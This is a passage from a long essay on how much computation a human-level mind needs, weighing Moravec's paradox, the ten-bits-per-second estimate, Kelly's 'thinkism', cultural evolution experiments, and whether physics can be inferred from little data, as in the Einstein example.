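4. So people overestimate how much computation reasoning needs.
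5. General intelligence is mostly reasoning, so they overestimate how much it needs too.

There is good evidence that the feeling of mental effort is a bad measure of how much energy the brain is using. The neurologist Marcus Raichle found that the brain's energy use typically rises by less than 5% when people go from resting to a demanding task. A person's brain therefore uses about as much energy during long division as it does while they look out of the window. The psychologist Robert Kurzban and colleagues proposed in 2013 that the feeling of effort reflects what else we could be doing with the same mental abilities. On their theory, long division feels hard because it stops us from thinking about anything more rewarding.

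The history of AI also supports this part of the charge. By 1961, a program could solve many of the integrals in a university calculus course on a computer far slower than a modern watch. In 1966, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gave students the summer to build much of a system that could see, but computer vision took decades. Moravec wrote in 1988 that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, and difficult or impossible to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. This became known as Moravec's paradox.

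His explanation was evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so natural selection has had time to make those abilities efficient and effortless. Abstract thought is so recent that we do it badly. Someone who multiplies two ten-digit numbers on paper does 100 single-digit multiplications and a similar number of additions. If this takes five minutes and the brain performs 10^14 FLOP/s, as Byrnes estimates, the brain uses about 3 × 10^16 FLOP to complete a couple of hundred steps, far more than almost any machine would need.

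Arithmetic isn't much like science, though. The programs that solved integrals couldn't understand a children's story, and giving machines common sense turned out to be about as hard as giving them sight.

Modern networks don't fit the paradox very well either. MobileNet, a small network that Google published in 2017, uses about 10^9 FLOP to classify a photograph, and it chooses the right label from 1,000 options about 70% of the time. A language model with 32 billion parameters uses over fifty times as much computation to produce a single token. Labelling photographs is only a small part of seeing, and most of the language model's parameters may be used to store facts rather than to reason. Still, today's AI alone would not suggest that perception takes far more computation than reasoning.

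The conclusion about general intelligence is the weakest part of the charge. If people overestimate what reasoning needs and underestimate what perception needs, their estimate for a mind that does both could be too high or too low. The pioneers of AI were too optimistic. Simon predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. If the effort of thinking misled him, it made everything except hard thinking look easy, so he underestimated the overall difficulty.

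The main estimates of the brain's computation don't depend on how hard thinking feels. Carlsmith and Byrnes counted synapses across the whole brain, including the parts that see and move. Someone could argue that they should have counted only the parts that reason. The size of the prefrontal cortex, the area behind the forehead that is most involved in planning, gives a rough idea of how much difference that would make. It has about 8% of the cortex's neurons, or about 1.3 billion of the brain's 86 billion. If reasoning needed nothing else, and computation were proportional to the number of neurons, Byrnes's 10^14 FLOP/s would fall to about 1.5 × 10^12. That is still 15,000 times what a home computer from 1995 could do, and reasoning surely also uses other parts of the brain, such as those involved in memory and language.

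### Ten bits a second

A recent argument seems to support the view that thinking needs little computation. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate how much information people's behaviour contains. Markus Meister told The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, that one way to think of this rate is as the number of yes-or-no decisions a person can make in a second. One example is an expert typist copying out a manuscript. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information, so the sum is:

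- 2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

Other skills give similar results. A Rubik's cube has about 2^65 arrangements, and a champion at solving it blindfolded memorises one in about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 12 bits per second. A pack of cards has about 2^226 possible orders, and the record for memorising one was 12.74 seconds, a rate of 18 bits per second. The highest rates in the survey, for reading, speech and recognising objects, are between about 30 and 50 bits per second.

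The senses take in far more. A cone, a colour-detecting cell in the eye, can transmit about 270 bits per second. Each eye has 6 million cones, so one eye's cones can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second. Zheng and Meister round the ratio of sensory input to behaviour to 100 million and say it may be the largest unexplained number in brain science. A single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits per second, the same rate as a whole person's behaviour.

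They also think that people misjudge this when they go by their own experience. A visual scene feels sharp and colourful all over, but only the centre is, as anyone can check by staring at one letter on a page and trying to read the letters around it. We don't notice because whatever part we look at is sharp. Zheng and Meister suspect that the feeling of having an inner life too rich to put into words is a similar illusion, which arises because we could think many different things in the next second and so feel as if we were thinking all of them.

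The 10-bit figure leaves out a lot by design. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that pressing a different key counts as information because it changes the text, but pressing the same key slightly harder does not. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the rate would be vastly higher if it included the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. For conscious tasks and memories, he found the argument "pretty airtight". So the figure applies mainly to deliberate thought and action, and leaves out much of the movement control that Moravec found hard to program.

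The amount of information in an answer doesn't measure how much computation it took to find, so deliberate thought may need a lot of computation even if its answers contain few bits. Deep Blue examined up to 200 million chess positions per second and often spent about three minutes on a move, which allowed it to examine up to 36 billion positions. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so its choice contained only about five bits. Whether White can force a win from the start of the game is a yes-or-no question, with one bit in its answer, and no computer has been able to settle it.

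Language models also do a lot of computation for each bit of output. The 32-billion-parameter model needs 3.2 × 10^11 FLOP/s to produce five tokens per second, which is about 20 characters, or 20 bits. That is about 1.6 × 10^10 FLOP per bit. A brain that performs 10^14 FLOP/s and puts out 10 bits per second uses 10^13 FLOP per bit, about 600 times as many. Most of the brain's computation may be unnecessary, or the brain may be doing something the model isn't.

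Zheng and Meister think the brain has an "outer" part that handles fast signals from the senses and to the muscles, and an "inner" part that works with the few bits needed to decide what to do. The outer part plausibly needs billions of neurons, but they have no good explanation for why the inner part needs that many. They reject the idea that neurons are so noisy that they work only in large groups, because one neuron in a monkey's cortex can tell two images apart as precisely as the whole monkey can.

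The low rate is more informative about memory. Zheng and Meister estimate that someone who absorbed information as fast as the card champion, day and night for 100 years, would take in less than 4 gigabytes. That is less than Byrnes's original 10 gigabytes and would fit easily in the memory of a gaming graphics card.

Kim Peek's reported memory is hard to reconcile with this limit. At 10 bits per second, he would have needed 76 years without sleep to take in the 3 gigabytes of books he reportedly memorised, but he died at 58. Either the stories about him are exaggerated or some people can learn considerably faster. The estimate also assumes that the brain learns almost nothing from the senses unconsciously. The main example is a kitten raised among vertical stripes, whose brain had to learn only about two bits to adjust to the range of angles around it, but learning what thousands of objects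 look like must take far more.

### Do people who live by thinking overrate it?

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, accuses believers in superintelligence of a mistake he calls "thinkism", the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. In *The Thinkism Fallacy*, on his blog The Technium, he says it appeals to "smart guys who like to think", because they credit their own success to their intelligence and expect more intelligence to bring more success at everything. His argument is roughly this:

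1. People who are good at abstract thought experience their achievements as the result of thinking.
2. They notice much less how far they relied on other people's data, failed experiments and equipment.
3. They assume that discovery in general works the way their own successes seemed to.
4. So they overestimate what thinking can achieve, and underestimate the data and trials that discovery needs.

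Another critic of AI forecasts similarly guesses that people who think a lot about AI overvalue conceptual thinking, the kind that fits easily into words, code or mathematics, because it is the best part of their own thinking. He also blames schools, which reward children for that kind of thinking above everything else.

In his original essay, *Thinkism*, Kelly imagines that a machine smarter than any human appears on 12 February 2045, Kurzweil's 97th birthday. Kelly thinks not much would happen the next day. The machine couldn't work out how cells age by reading everything biologists have published, because the necessary experiments haven't been done, and experiments on living things take months or years however fast the experimenter thinks. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a particle collider. He agrees that the machine could speed up science and run simulations,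 but someone would have to check the simulations against real cells.

How much this slows things down depends on how much of the work isn't thinking. If experiments, deliveries and construction take up a fifth of a project's time, a machine that thinks instantly can make the project at most five times faster. The critic imagines a brilliant machine waiting four days for a shipment of niobium, a metal it needs for its next experiment. One reader replied that a better thinker would consider more options, and so would be more likely to find a faster way of getting niobium. On this view, better thinking can also shrink the fifth, but neither Kelly nor his opponents have a figure for how much.

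People also disagree about what "intelligence" covers. Kelly says that solving problems also takes imagination, perseverance and intuition, and that the cleverest scientists are often not the most innovative. But imagination and intuition happen in the brain too. Yudkowsky has argued that people underestimate AI when they hear "intelligence" and picture a professor with a high IQ and no social skills, because the abilities that make people persuasive or inventive are also cognitive. He points out that no chimpanzee runs a company. If he is right, some of the things Kelly lists are part of intelligence. Kelly's case is strongest on data and experiments, which are not.

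If effort misleads people, intelligence needs less computation than they think, but if Kelly is right that thinkism misleads them, getting anything useful out of intelligence needs more than they think. Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky that a home computer could be enough can use the charge about effort against people who expect a supercomputer, and those people can reply with thinkism.

Both charges could be true, because they are mostly about different requirements. A mind that needs a hundred experiments to make a discovery needs time, equipment and experience, but no more FLOP/s while it waits for the results. If it practises in simulations instead, the extra computation goes into training or search. So the charge of thinkism is a poor objection to the claim that a gaming card could run a human-level mind, but a much better one to the claim that such a mind would quickly transform the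 world.

### When is this kind of charge an argument?

Explaining why someone believes something doesn't show that it is false. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. He was right about the structure, even though a daydream is a very bad reason to believe anything about chemistry.

An explanation of this kind does matter if the person would have held the belief whether or not it was true, and has no other evidence for it. Suppose a passenger says the train leaves at three, and we learn that he was reading last year's timetable. The train may still leave at three, but his statement is no longer much reason to expect that, and it is no reason to expect the train at some other time.

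How much the charges weaken an estimate therefore depends on how it was reached. Yudkowsky gave almost no derivation for his remark about the 286, and most of the forecasts behind the Metaculus median also came with almost none, so evidence that intuition misleads people about thinking is a reason to give both less weight. Byrnes multiplied numbers of synapses by firing rates, which anyone can check. But he then divided by about 100 without justifying it, so a critic could fairly ask whether he did so because thinking seems simple to him.

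People in the debate sometimes rely openly on introspection. When a critic asked Ruthenis how he knew that humans have general intelligence, and whether he was generalizing from his own thinking to other people's, he answered "More or less". He added that people have never met anything they couldn't model, given enough working memory. The critic preferred to cite the fact that humans learned to do science. Since this is better evidence for the same conclusion, objecting to Ruthenis's introspection would do little to weaken that conclusion.

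We can also correct for a bias if we know its size. If a kitchen scale always reads 50 grams too high, we can subtract 50 grams. But nobody has measured how much the feeling of effort raises estimates of the computation intelligence needs, or how much a life of abstract thought lowers estimates of the data needed for discovery, so we don't know how much to correct either estimate.

These charges are also easy to turn on the person making them. An experimenter who says that theorists overrate thinking may overrate experiments for the same reason. The same could be said of Kelly, a writer and editor who thinks that creativity and persistence are underrated. According to Alexander, Berman suggested that philosophers who deny conscious experience may have less of it, which would explain their view whatever arguments they gave. Those philosophers could reply that Berman has an unusually vivid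 inner life and can't imagine being without it.

Alexander's own post shows how this can go wrong. He noticed that most of the women he knew rejected the generalisations that writers on seduction make about women. He suggested that they were generalising from themselves, because women who discuss psychology with a shy, geeky man aren't representative. But the women whom seduction writers meet aren't representative either, and he mostly relied on those writers' own claims of success. Galton made a similar mistake when he drew conclusions about all scientists from the first few who surprised him.

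A survey like Galton's could be more useful than trading accusations. Someone could ask a few hundred AI researchers how much effort thinking takes them and how much of their success they credit to it, then ask how much computation and how many experiments a machine scientist would need. If those who find thinking effortful gave higher estimates of computation, and those who credit their success to thinking expected fewer experiments, that would be some reason to suspect that experience was shaping their answers. Such a survey wouldn't show which researchers were right, and nobody appears to have run one.

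## Does technology come from understanding or from accumulated trial and error?

Kelly says that thinking alone can't solve problems. Some researchers who study human evolution go further and argue that people developed much of their technology without understanding why it worked. They say people copied one another for generations and kept whatever worked slightly better, a process they call cultural evolution. If they are right, a single human brain may be less impressive than it looks, and its computation is only a tiny part of what went into human abilities.

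The anthropologist Joseph Henrich made the best-known case for accumulated trial and error in his 2015 book *The Secret of Our Success*. According to Marginal Revolution's *Improving But Not Learning by Doing* (2018), his examples show that complex technology often came from "many, small, poorly understood improvements" rather than from intelligence.

### Cassava and the Arctic

Cassava is a starchy root whose bitter varieties release cyanide. Henrich describes how the Tukanoan people of the Colombian Amazon make it safe. They scrape and grate the roots, then wash the pulp to separate the liquid from the fibre and starch. They boil the liquid into a drink, but let the fibre and starch sit for two more days before baking them.

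Boiling cassava is enough to remove the bitter taste and prevent immediate sickness, but people who skip the extra days of processing may slowly poison themselves, and the damage can take years to appear. A cook who tested skipping those days would see no harm, so they would seem unnecessary. Henrich concludes that people do better by copying the whole procedure faithfully, even though they can't say what each step is for. In the 16th century the Portuguese took cassava to Africa without the Amazonian methods of processing it, and cyanide poisoning from cassava is still a health problem there.

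The example shows that a procedure can work for people who can't explain it. It is weaker evidence about how anyone found the procedure, because bitterness and sudden sickness would have given early cooks some clues, and nobody recorded what they were thinking.

O'Madagain and Tomasello (2021) make a different criticism in *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture*. A person who copies a technique without understanding it will succeed as long as nothing changes. If the usual materials run out, or the tool has to do a new job, it often helps to know why the old method worked. Understanding can also help people keep to a method that works. In parts of Central Africa, outbreaks of konzo, a disease that paralyses the legs, have followed when families shortened the soaking that removes the poison from cassava. Someone who knew why cassava was soaked would have had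 a reason not to shorten it.

Henrich also cites the fate of European explorers. In 1845 Sir John Franklin set out with two ships to find a route through the Arctic. Ice trapped the ships near King William Island, and all 129 men died in a region where Inuit families had long lived. About sixty years later Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island. He learned from the Inuit how to dress and travel in the cold, and got home. He had only six companions to feed, though, and the island might not have supported 129 men even if they had hunted as well as the Inuit.

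Franklin's men had ordinary human brains and a strong incentive to use them, so their deaths are good evidence that people can't quickly reinvent what a culture knows. But their deaths don't show how the Inuit acquired their knowledge. A hunter who designs a better harpoon may understand why it is better.

### How trial and error can accumulate

In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell described a general mechanism that he called blind variation and selective retention. People vary what they do, keep the variations that work better, and build on them. "Blind" means that nobody knows in advance which variation will help, though the variations don't have to be random.

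Trial and error is much faster when people can keep partial improvements. Suppose a technique has ten steps and there are ten ways to do each, only one of which is right. If the technique is useless until every step is right, someone may have to try all 10^10 combinations. If each correct step makes the result a little better, people can fix one step at a time and need at most 90 changes. They don't have to understand any of the steps, but they must be able to tell when the result has improved. With cassava, a single cook can hardly tell, so selection would have to work slowly, through some families or villages being healthier than others.

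Campbell thought that individual thinking also works by trial and error. In his view, a person tests ideas against a mental model of the world and discards most of them before acting. Understanding then replaces physical trials with mental ones, which take computation but no materials.

### A wheel that got faster

In 2019 Maxime Derex and colleagues published an experiment that tracked how a technology improved and measured whether people understood it. They used a four-spoked wheel that rolled down a one-metre track. Each spoke had a weight that could sit in any of 12 positions, giving 12^4 = 20,736 possible designs. The wheel speeds up more easily with its weights near the hub, but it also gets a better start if they are slightly off balance, with the heavy side in the right place. The best design balances these two effects.

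French university students worked in chains of five. Each student had five attempts, and everyone after the first could see the previous student's last two designs and how fast each one went. A chain therefore tested at most 25 designs. Across 14 chains, the average speed rose from 123.6 metres per hour on the first student's last attempt to 145.7 on the fifth student's, which closed more than 70% of the gap to the maximum of about 154.

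After their attempts, the students looked at ten pairs of wheels and predicted which wheel in each pair would be faster. The first students in the chains averaged 4.6 correct answers and the last averaged 4.5, so the students' understanding apparently hadn't improved even though the wheel had.

In another 14 chains, students could also write down a theory for the next person, but the wheels didn't improve any faster. Of the 56 students who received a theory, only six got one that mentioned both effects, 32 got one that mentioned a single effect, and 18 got something irrelevant. Students who inherited half of the right theory understood that half better and the other half worse. They tended to try only designs that fitted the theory, so they had less chance to discover what it left out.

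However, the students mostly kept the wheel balanced or put the extra weight on the side where it helped, so they weren't searching blindly in the everyday sense. Olivier Morin, a researcher who was not involved in the study, told Scientific American that imperfect understanding is still understanding, and that learners "do not tinker at random" (*Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*). Twenty-five designs are about 0.1% of the possibilities, so a good hunch about where to look probably helped a lot.

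### Did the students understand more than the test showed?

In *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, the French psychologist François Osiurak and his colleagues argue that the test was at fault. For each pair of wheels, students could also answer "no difference", which was never correct. Students may have assumed that each of the three answers would be right about equally often. Such a student would choose "no difference" for about three of the ten pairs and couldn't score much above seven, however well they understood the wheel.

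Osiurak, Lasserre and colleagues (2021), in *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture*, therefore repeated the experiment in Lyon without that option and with longer tests. They found that understanding rose along with the speed of the wheel. The flaw they identified is real but doesn't fully explain the earlier result, because students who start at 4.6 still have room to improve before reaching seven.

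Osiurak's team credits the improvement to technical reasoning, a mostly wordless grasp of how physical objects behave. According to *Shaping the physical world to our ends*, a 2025 brain-imaging study, this reasoning differs from the abstract reasoning that intelligence tests measure because it requires knowledge of the physical world. Osiurak and Reynaud argue in *The elephant in the room* that researchers have overlooked this skill by concentrating too much on copying and teaching.

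Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, ran the experiment a third time, with 90 people in Gothenburg. They tested understanding with ten pairs of wheels, as Derex had, and also graded each person's written theory from 0 to 4. The wheels got faster again. Scores on the pairs rose only slightly and were unrelated to wheel speed, but the theories improved over the first four generations, and people with better theories tended to build faster wheels. The researchers conclude that the original test measured the wrong skill, because participants had practised building wheels but were tested on comparing pictures of them.

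That is a reasonable criticism, but the graded theories have their own problem. Participants read the previous person's theory before writing theirs, so a theory could improve because people copied it and added to it. Speed and theory quality both rose over the generations, so they would be correlated even if neither affected the other. People in Lyon may also have understood more because they had better wheels to learn from. To show that understanding drives improvement, researchers would have to change how much people understand and measure the effect on the technology.

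An experiment described in *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations* comes closer to separating reasoning from copying, because participants received incomplete information about earlier designs. A person can reconstruct what is missing by reasoning about the object, but not by copying alone. *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture* (2015) describes a basket-making experiment and similarly credits causal reasoning with helping people plan baskets they had never made before.

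None of these tasks is much like making a bow. Participants in the wheel experiments chose positions on a computer screen, and some in Gothenburg were surprised to notice a real wheel in front of them. Derex and colleagues point out that a bow has many more interacting properties than the wheel, which makes it harder to understand. Högberg and colleagues reply that hunters handle bows all their lives, while the participants spent about half an hour on the wheel. Both points are right, and we can't learn from a short experiment which matters more.

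### When trial and error stalls

In *Cognitive appeal promotes the persistence of inefficient solutions* (2026), Saral, Singh and colleagues, including Derex, show how accumulation can fail. They asked 480 people to feed nine virtual plants with blue, yellow and red nutrients. The best solution was to give each plant a single dose of blue, the cheapest nutrient. Participants were grouped into chains of four generations, with three people in each generation, and everyone after the first generation chose one earlier participant to learn from.

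When all the plants were grey, scores rose by about 17 points per generation. When the plants were coloured, many people matched the nutrients to the plants, mixing blue and red for a purple flower, for example. This cost about five times as much as the best solution, and scores showed no clear improvement across generations. Participants with coloured plants were just as good at choosing whom to copy, picking the highest scorer 78% of the time, compared with 72% for the grey plants. But only 52% of their solutions were unique, compared with 78% for the grey plants.

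So selective retention needs enough variation to work on, and an attractive wrong idea can reduce that variation. This supports Derex's earlier finding that a bad theory can narrow people's search. It also shows the value of good understanding, since anyone who realised that the colours were irrelevant could have escaped the trap at once.

### Are toddlers smarter than apes?

If technology comes mostly from accumulated culture, humans might not need much more raw intelligence than other apes. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave the same 16 tasks to chimpanzees, orangutans and two-and-a-half-year-old children. Ten concerned the physical world. In one, a tester hid a reward under one of three cups and moved the cups around. In another, the tester shook two cups, and the one that rattled contained the food. The other six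 tasks were social, such as following someone's gaze or copying a trick for opening a tube.

The children and chimpanzees did about equally well on the physical tasks, but the children did much better on the social ones. Tomasello and Moll (2010) argue that this counts against the idea that humans simply have "more cerebral computing power". If that were the only difference, the children should have been ahead by about the same amount on every kind of task.

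The tie on physical tasks is less surprising than it sounds. According to Mongabay's *Toddlers have higher social cognition skills than apes* (2007), the researchers chose children of that age because their physical skills were about level with a chimpanzee's. The chimpanzees were about ten years old on average, and ten-year-old children would presumably have beaten them at nearly everything. We can't tell from the experiment how much of that lead would come from schooling and how much from a larger brain that had nearly finished growing.

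The tests may also be too coarse. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports that 13 macaques and five baboons performed much like apes on them. Chimpanzees beat the macaques only at spatial understanding and tool use, although a chimpanzee's brain is several times as large. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that ravens, whose brains weigh about 15 grams, also performed much like apes. Brain size may matter surprisingly little for such problems, or the tests may miss a lot, as Schmitt and colleagues suspect, because their designers built them around human skills.

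### The strong version

*Limits to Learning*, an essay on the prospects of AGI, takes the cultural account about as far as it can go:

1. Evolution gave humans a powerful instinct to imitate.
2. Each person therefore starts with discoveries that other people made over thousands of years.
3. Almost nothing that makes a person look cleverer than a chimpanzee is that person's own invention.
4. So an individual human is barely more intelligent than a chimpanzee, if at all.
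5. What limits any mind, including an artificial one, is mainly the data it can learn from.

The essay argues that most people would never invent counting if nobody taught them, even though it seems simple when a child counts to a hundred. Educated Romans used clumsy numerals for centuries without coming up with the system we use now. The essay also claims that a chimpanzee's brain has enough capacity to read and write. ChatGPT does both with perhaps 10^11 to 10^12 parameters, while a chimpanzee has about 3 × 10^13 synapses, a third as many as a human. On this view, chimpanzees don't read and write because nobody knows how to set their synapses correctly.

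The comparison shows at most that a chimpanzee's brain could hold the skill, not that it could learn it, and most people would count a difference in how well two brains learn skills as a difference in intelligence. Psychologists have tried giving chimpanzees something like the data a child learns from. Around 1950 Keith and Catherine Hayes raised a chimpanzee called Viki in their home, and she learned to say about four words. Chimpanzees' throats are poorly suited to speech, but even chimpanzees that learned sign language never got close to a child's grammar.

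In the discussion below the essay, its author attributes such failures to chimpanzees' lack of the human drive to imitate, which may well be part of the explanation. But the author also writes in the essay that human brains grew because larger networks learn more from the same data. On that account, each human also learns more than a chimpanzee from the same data.

The argument about data is stronger. The Go program AlphaGo Zero surpassed centuries of human experience within days, but it could play against itself as often as needed. Nobody can learn medicine or rocketry that way without an accurate simulation. One question in the essay is whether you would rather have an IQ of 400 or every research paper from the next fifty years. Many people would take the papers. But somebody has to think of the experiments in those papers, and a better thinker might need fewer experiments.

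### Did better learners make culture possible?

The psychologist Steven Pinker and others think that individual intelligence came first, or at least contributed more. Chimpanzees also copy one another, and neighbouring groups have different customs, such as ways of cracking nuts, but these customs hardly build up over time. To copy a complicated technique, a learner has to work out what the other person is trying to do and which steps matter. Someone also has to invent improvements worth copying.

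Henrich agrees that human brains improved, and argues that culture made larger brains worth the energy they use. People who could learn more from their elders had more children, and their descendants could maintain a richer culture. Högberg and colleagues likewise think that social learning and reasoning about causes evolved together. The disagreement is therefore mostly about what the larger brains were for, and very little of the evidence above bears on that.

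A participant in an online discussion of Henrich's ideas described two ways to think about general intelligence:

- a general learning algorithm + data
- a learning algorithm + general data

People who favour the first formula see the moon landing as evidence of what a brain that evolved on the savannah can do. Those who favour the second point out that the Americans had to recruit German engineers who had already built rockets. Another participant said that Henrich goes too far but is right about at least 30% to 50% of how humans learn.

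These percentages are guesses, and it is unclear what they would measure. A chimpanzee in a library and a child alone in a forest would both learn almost none of what an ordinary schoolchild learns. A human brain and human culture are each close to useless without the other, so it makes little sense to ask what share of the result each contributes.

### What culture does to the cost

The strong version reduces the computation needed to run a mind by less than one might expect. If a chimpanzee's brain is enough, and computation is proportional to the number of synapses, Byrnes's estimate falls only from 10^14 FLOP/s to about 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s. According to the essay, a cat's brain could also match GPT-4 if someone could set its synapses. A cat has about a seventieth as many neurons as a person, which would lower the estimate to 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP/s, still 14,000 times what a 1995 home computer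 could do.

Culture can also save each person computation by passing on recipes. Following a recipe takes little computation but works only while the world stays the same. People can adapt to changes if they learn causes, which takes more computation. *Environmental variability shapes the representational format of cultural learning* (Roberts-Gaal, Bolic and Cushman, 2025) reports an experiment on this trade-off, in which 1,093 people played a fishing game and left advice for the next generation. When the same bait kept catching the same fish, 96% of the final generation's messages mentioned bait, and only 24% mentioned which fish to aim for. When the baits' effects changed between generations, 79% mentioned the fish, and many explained which bait had caught which.

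A mind that runs cheaply on inherited recipes still depends on whoever found them. About 100 billion people have ever lived. If they averaged about 32 years each, and their brains performed 10^14 FLOP/s, the total is:

- 10^11 people × 10^9 seconds × 10^14 FLOP/s = 10^34 FLOP

This is a hundred billion times the computation in one person's first 32 years, and about 20 million times the computation used to train Grok 4. It is a very rough guide to how much computation human knowledge required, because people used most of it for seeing, walking and learning what others already knew. It also leaves out the harvests, shipwrecks and failed experiments from which people learned which ideas worked. No amount of computation could have replaced all of those without observing the world.

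A new machine doesn't have to repeat this history, since it can learn from what people wrote down. Language models acquired a great deal of knowledge this way, with a tiny fraction of the computation. But the written record leaves out much of what people know how to do with their hands, and it rarely includes failed attempts. A machine has to run its own trials to learn what wasn't recorded.

Machines could at least preserve the results more easily than people do. In the plant experiment, fewer than one participant in five started with the exact solution they had inherited. A computer can copy everything a trained network has learned, without errors, to any number of machines with room for it. *Limits to Learning* treats this as the real danger from AI, because a large group of artificial agents could build up its own culture even if none of them was much cleverer than a person.

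## How much of a scientific discovery can be had by thinking alone?

People may have learned to process cassava through generations of trial and error, but nobody discovered general relativity that way. Physics is therefore the best answer to Kelly's charge of thinkism. If a strong enough mind could work out most of science from existing observations, computation could replace many telescopes and laboratories.

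### Physics from four pictures

Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) makes the most ambitious case for discovery by thought alone. On an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein, the stars start to flicker, with one star brightening or dimming each second. People record the changes as 1s and 0s. After about a month and a half they have 4,194,304 bits, or half a megabyte, and the flickering stops for ten years.

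The bits come in groups of 32, and the pattern roughly repeats every 512 groups, so people lay them out as a grid with 512 columns and 256 rows. After years of work, two theories remain. In one, the grid is a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space. In the other, it is the output of a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all follow one simple rule. To check that they aren't just fitting theories to the data, people show bright students the first 32 rows and see how well the students' theories predict the other 224.

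The first 128 bits of a second grid rule out the automaton, and a third grid, ten years later, shows how the objects accelerate. Physicists predict the fifth grid almost exactly, having worked out much of the physics of another universe from four still pictures totaling two megabytes.

Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently. He thinks a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though it might still prefer Newton's theory. He accepts that one bit can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities. But 27 bits are enough to pick one theory out of 134 million, and a single webcam image contains millions of bits.

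This limit comes from Solomonoff induction, which no computer can run. The people in the story get by with little data only because they think about it for so long. At Cotra's figure of 10^15 FLOP/s, a brain performs about 3 × 10^22 FLOP in a year. A million researchers spending ten years on each grid would use 3 × 10^29 FLOP per grid, about 600 times what xAI used to train Grok 4. So the story supports the idea that thought can replace data, but not that such thought takes little computation.

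### Would an apple be enough?

In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), a computational physicist tried to take the webcam claim literally. The physicist agrees that the first few frames would be very informative. From them, a superintelligence might infer that there are objects, that they move in three dimensions and that the apple is speeding up. But after 2,000 frames, the next would add almost no information.

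The video shows no sign that masses attract each other. Two falling apples accelerate downwards at the same rate and don't visibly move towards each other, so a viewer who had never heard of the Earth would take them as evidence against Newton's theory. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart do attract each other, but in ten seconds each would move only about a nanometre. (The essay's figure is a tenth of that, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder. To measure this kind of force in 1798, Henry Cavendish needed 160-kilogram balls, a very delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

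The physicist also tricked readers of the essay by asking them to imagine deducing relativity from a picture of an apple and one of some grass. Both pictures are computer graphics, made with software that contains neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's.

A commenter replied that the two theories predict almost the same motion for an apple, so the video can't distinguish them and the choice depends on which is simpler. General relativity fits into one short equation, and a superintelligence might find it as natural as Newton's law. The physicist answered that Newton's law takes fewer symbols and less code. The commenter thought this confused the length of a theory's description with the compute needed to simulate it.

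Yudkowsky may well be right that a superintelligence would have general relativity on its long list of possible theories. The mathematician Bernhard Riemann worked out the necessary geometry in the 1850s without any data about gravity. But the superintelligence couldn't use its list to correct a satellite's clock, because it wouldn't know which theory to apply. The physicist expects an AI to make scientific discoveries far faster than people did, but only if it has the same observations.

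### How Einstein found general relativity

In 1919 astronomers photographed stars near the eclipsed Sun to test Einstein's prediction that gravity bends light. Einstein was asked how he would have felt if the photographs had contradicted it, and he reportedly said he would have felt sorry for the Lord, because the theory was correct. In *Einstein's Arrogance*, Yudkowsky argues that this confidence was reasonable. He reasons that there are so many possible theories that it takes a lot of evidence just to single one out for attention, and someone who has that much probably has the little more needed to be confident in it.

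In an example from the discussion in *[SEQ RERUN] Einstein's Arrogance*, general relativity starts out as a 29.3-bit hypothesis, with odds of about 1 in 660 million. With 29.5 bits of evidence, it would be slightly more likely than not, and another five bits would raise its probability to about 97%. So only a narrow range of evidence would have been enough for Einstein to notice the theory but not enough to make him confident in it. One reader objected that someone whose evidence supports a 55% probability should believe the theory at 55%, however unusual that position is.

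A bigger problem is that people don't find theories this way. They may notice a theory because it is elegant or because the mathematics is already available. *Einstein's Speed*, another of Yudkowsky's essays, is about this earlier stage, when scientists have to decide which ideas are worth testing with little guidance from the public rules of science. Einstein's notebooks and letters are an unusually good record of how he did this, and historians such as John Norton, Jürgen Renn and Michel Janssen have used them to reconstruct much of his work.

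Einstein began working toward general relativity in 1907 with the thought that a person in free fall doesn't feel their own weight. An essay in Strange Horizons traces the theory to a coincidence in Newton's account of gravity that bothered Einstein and hardly anyone else. The mass that makes an object hard to push is the same as the mass that gravity pulls on. This was also an experimental result, which the Hungarian physicist Loránd Eötvös had confirmed by 1890 to within about one part in twenty million.

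In 1912 Einstein asked his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician, for help. Grossmann introduced him to Riemann's geometry and to the methods that Gregorio Ricci-Curbastro and Tullio Levi-Civita had since developed for it. That winter, Einstein wrote equations very close to the final ones in his notebook, then rejected them because he mistakenly thought they couldn't reproduce Newton's law for weak gravity. In 1913 he and Grossmann published a theory with the wrong equations. Einstein defended it for two years, partly by arguing that equations of the right kind were impossible.

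Einstein had evidence against the wrong theory almost from the start. Mercury's orbit slowly rotates, and about 43 arcseconds of the rotation per century (roughly a hundredth of a degree) had no accepted explanation. In 1913, Einstein and his friend Michele Besso calculated that the theory explained only 18 of them. Einstein kept the theory anyway. In March 1914, as astronomers prepared to test it at an eclipse that summer, he told Besso that he no longer doubted it, whether or not the observation succeeded. War broke out before the astronomers could photograph the eclipse. The theory predicted only half the correct bending of light, yet Einstein was as sure of it in 1914 as he was of its correct replacement in 1919.

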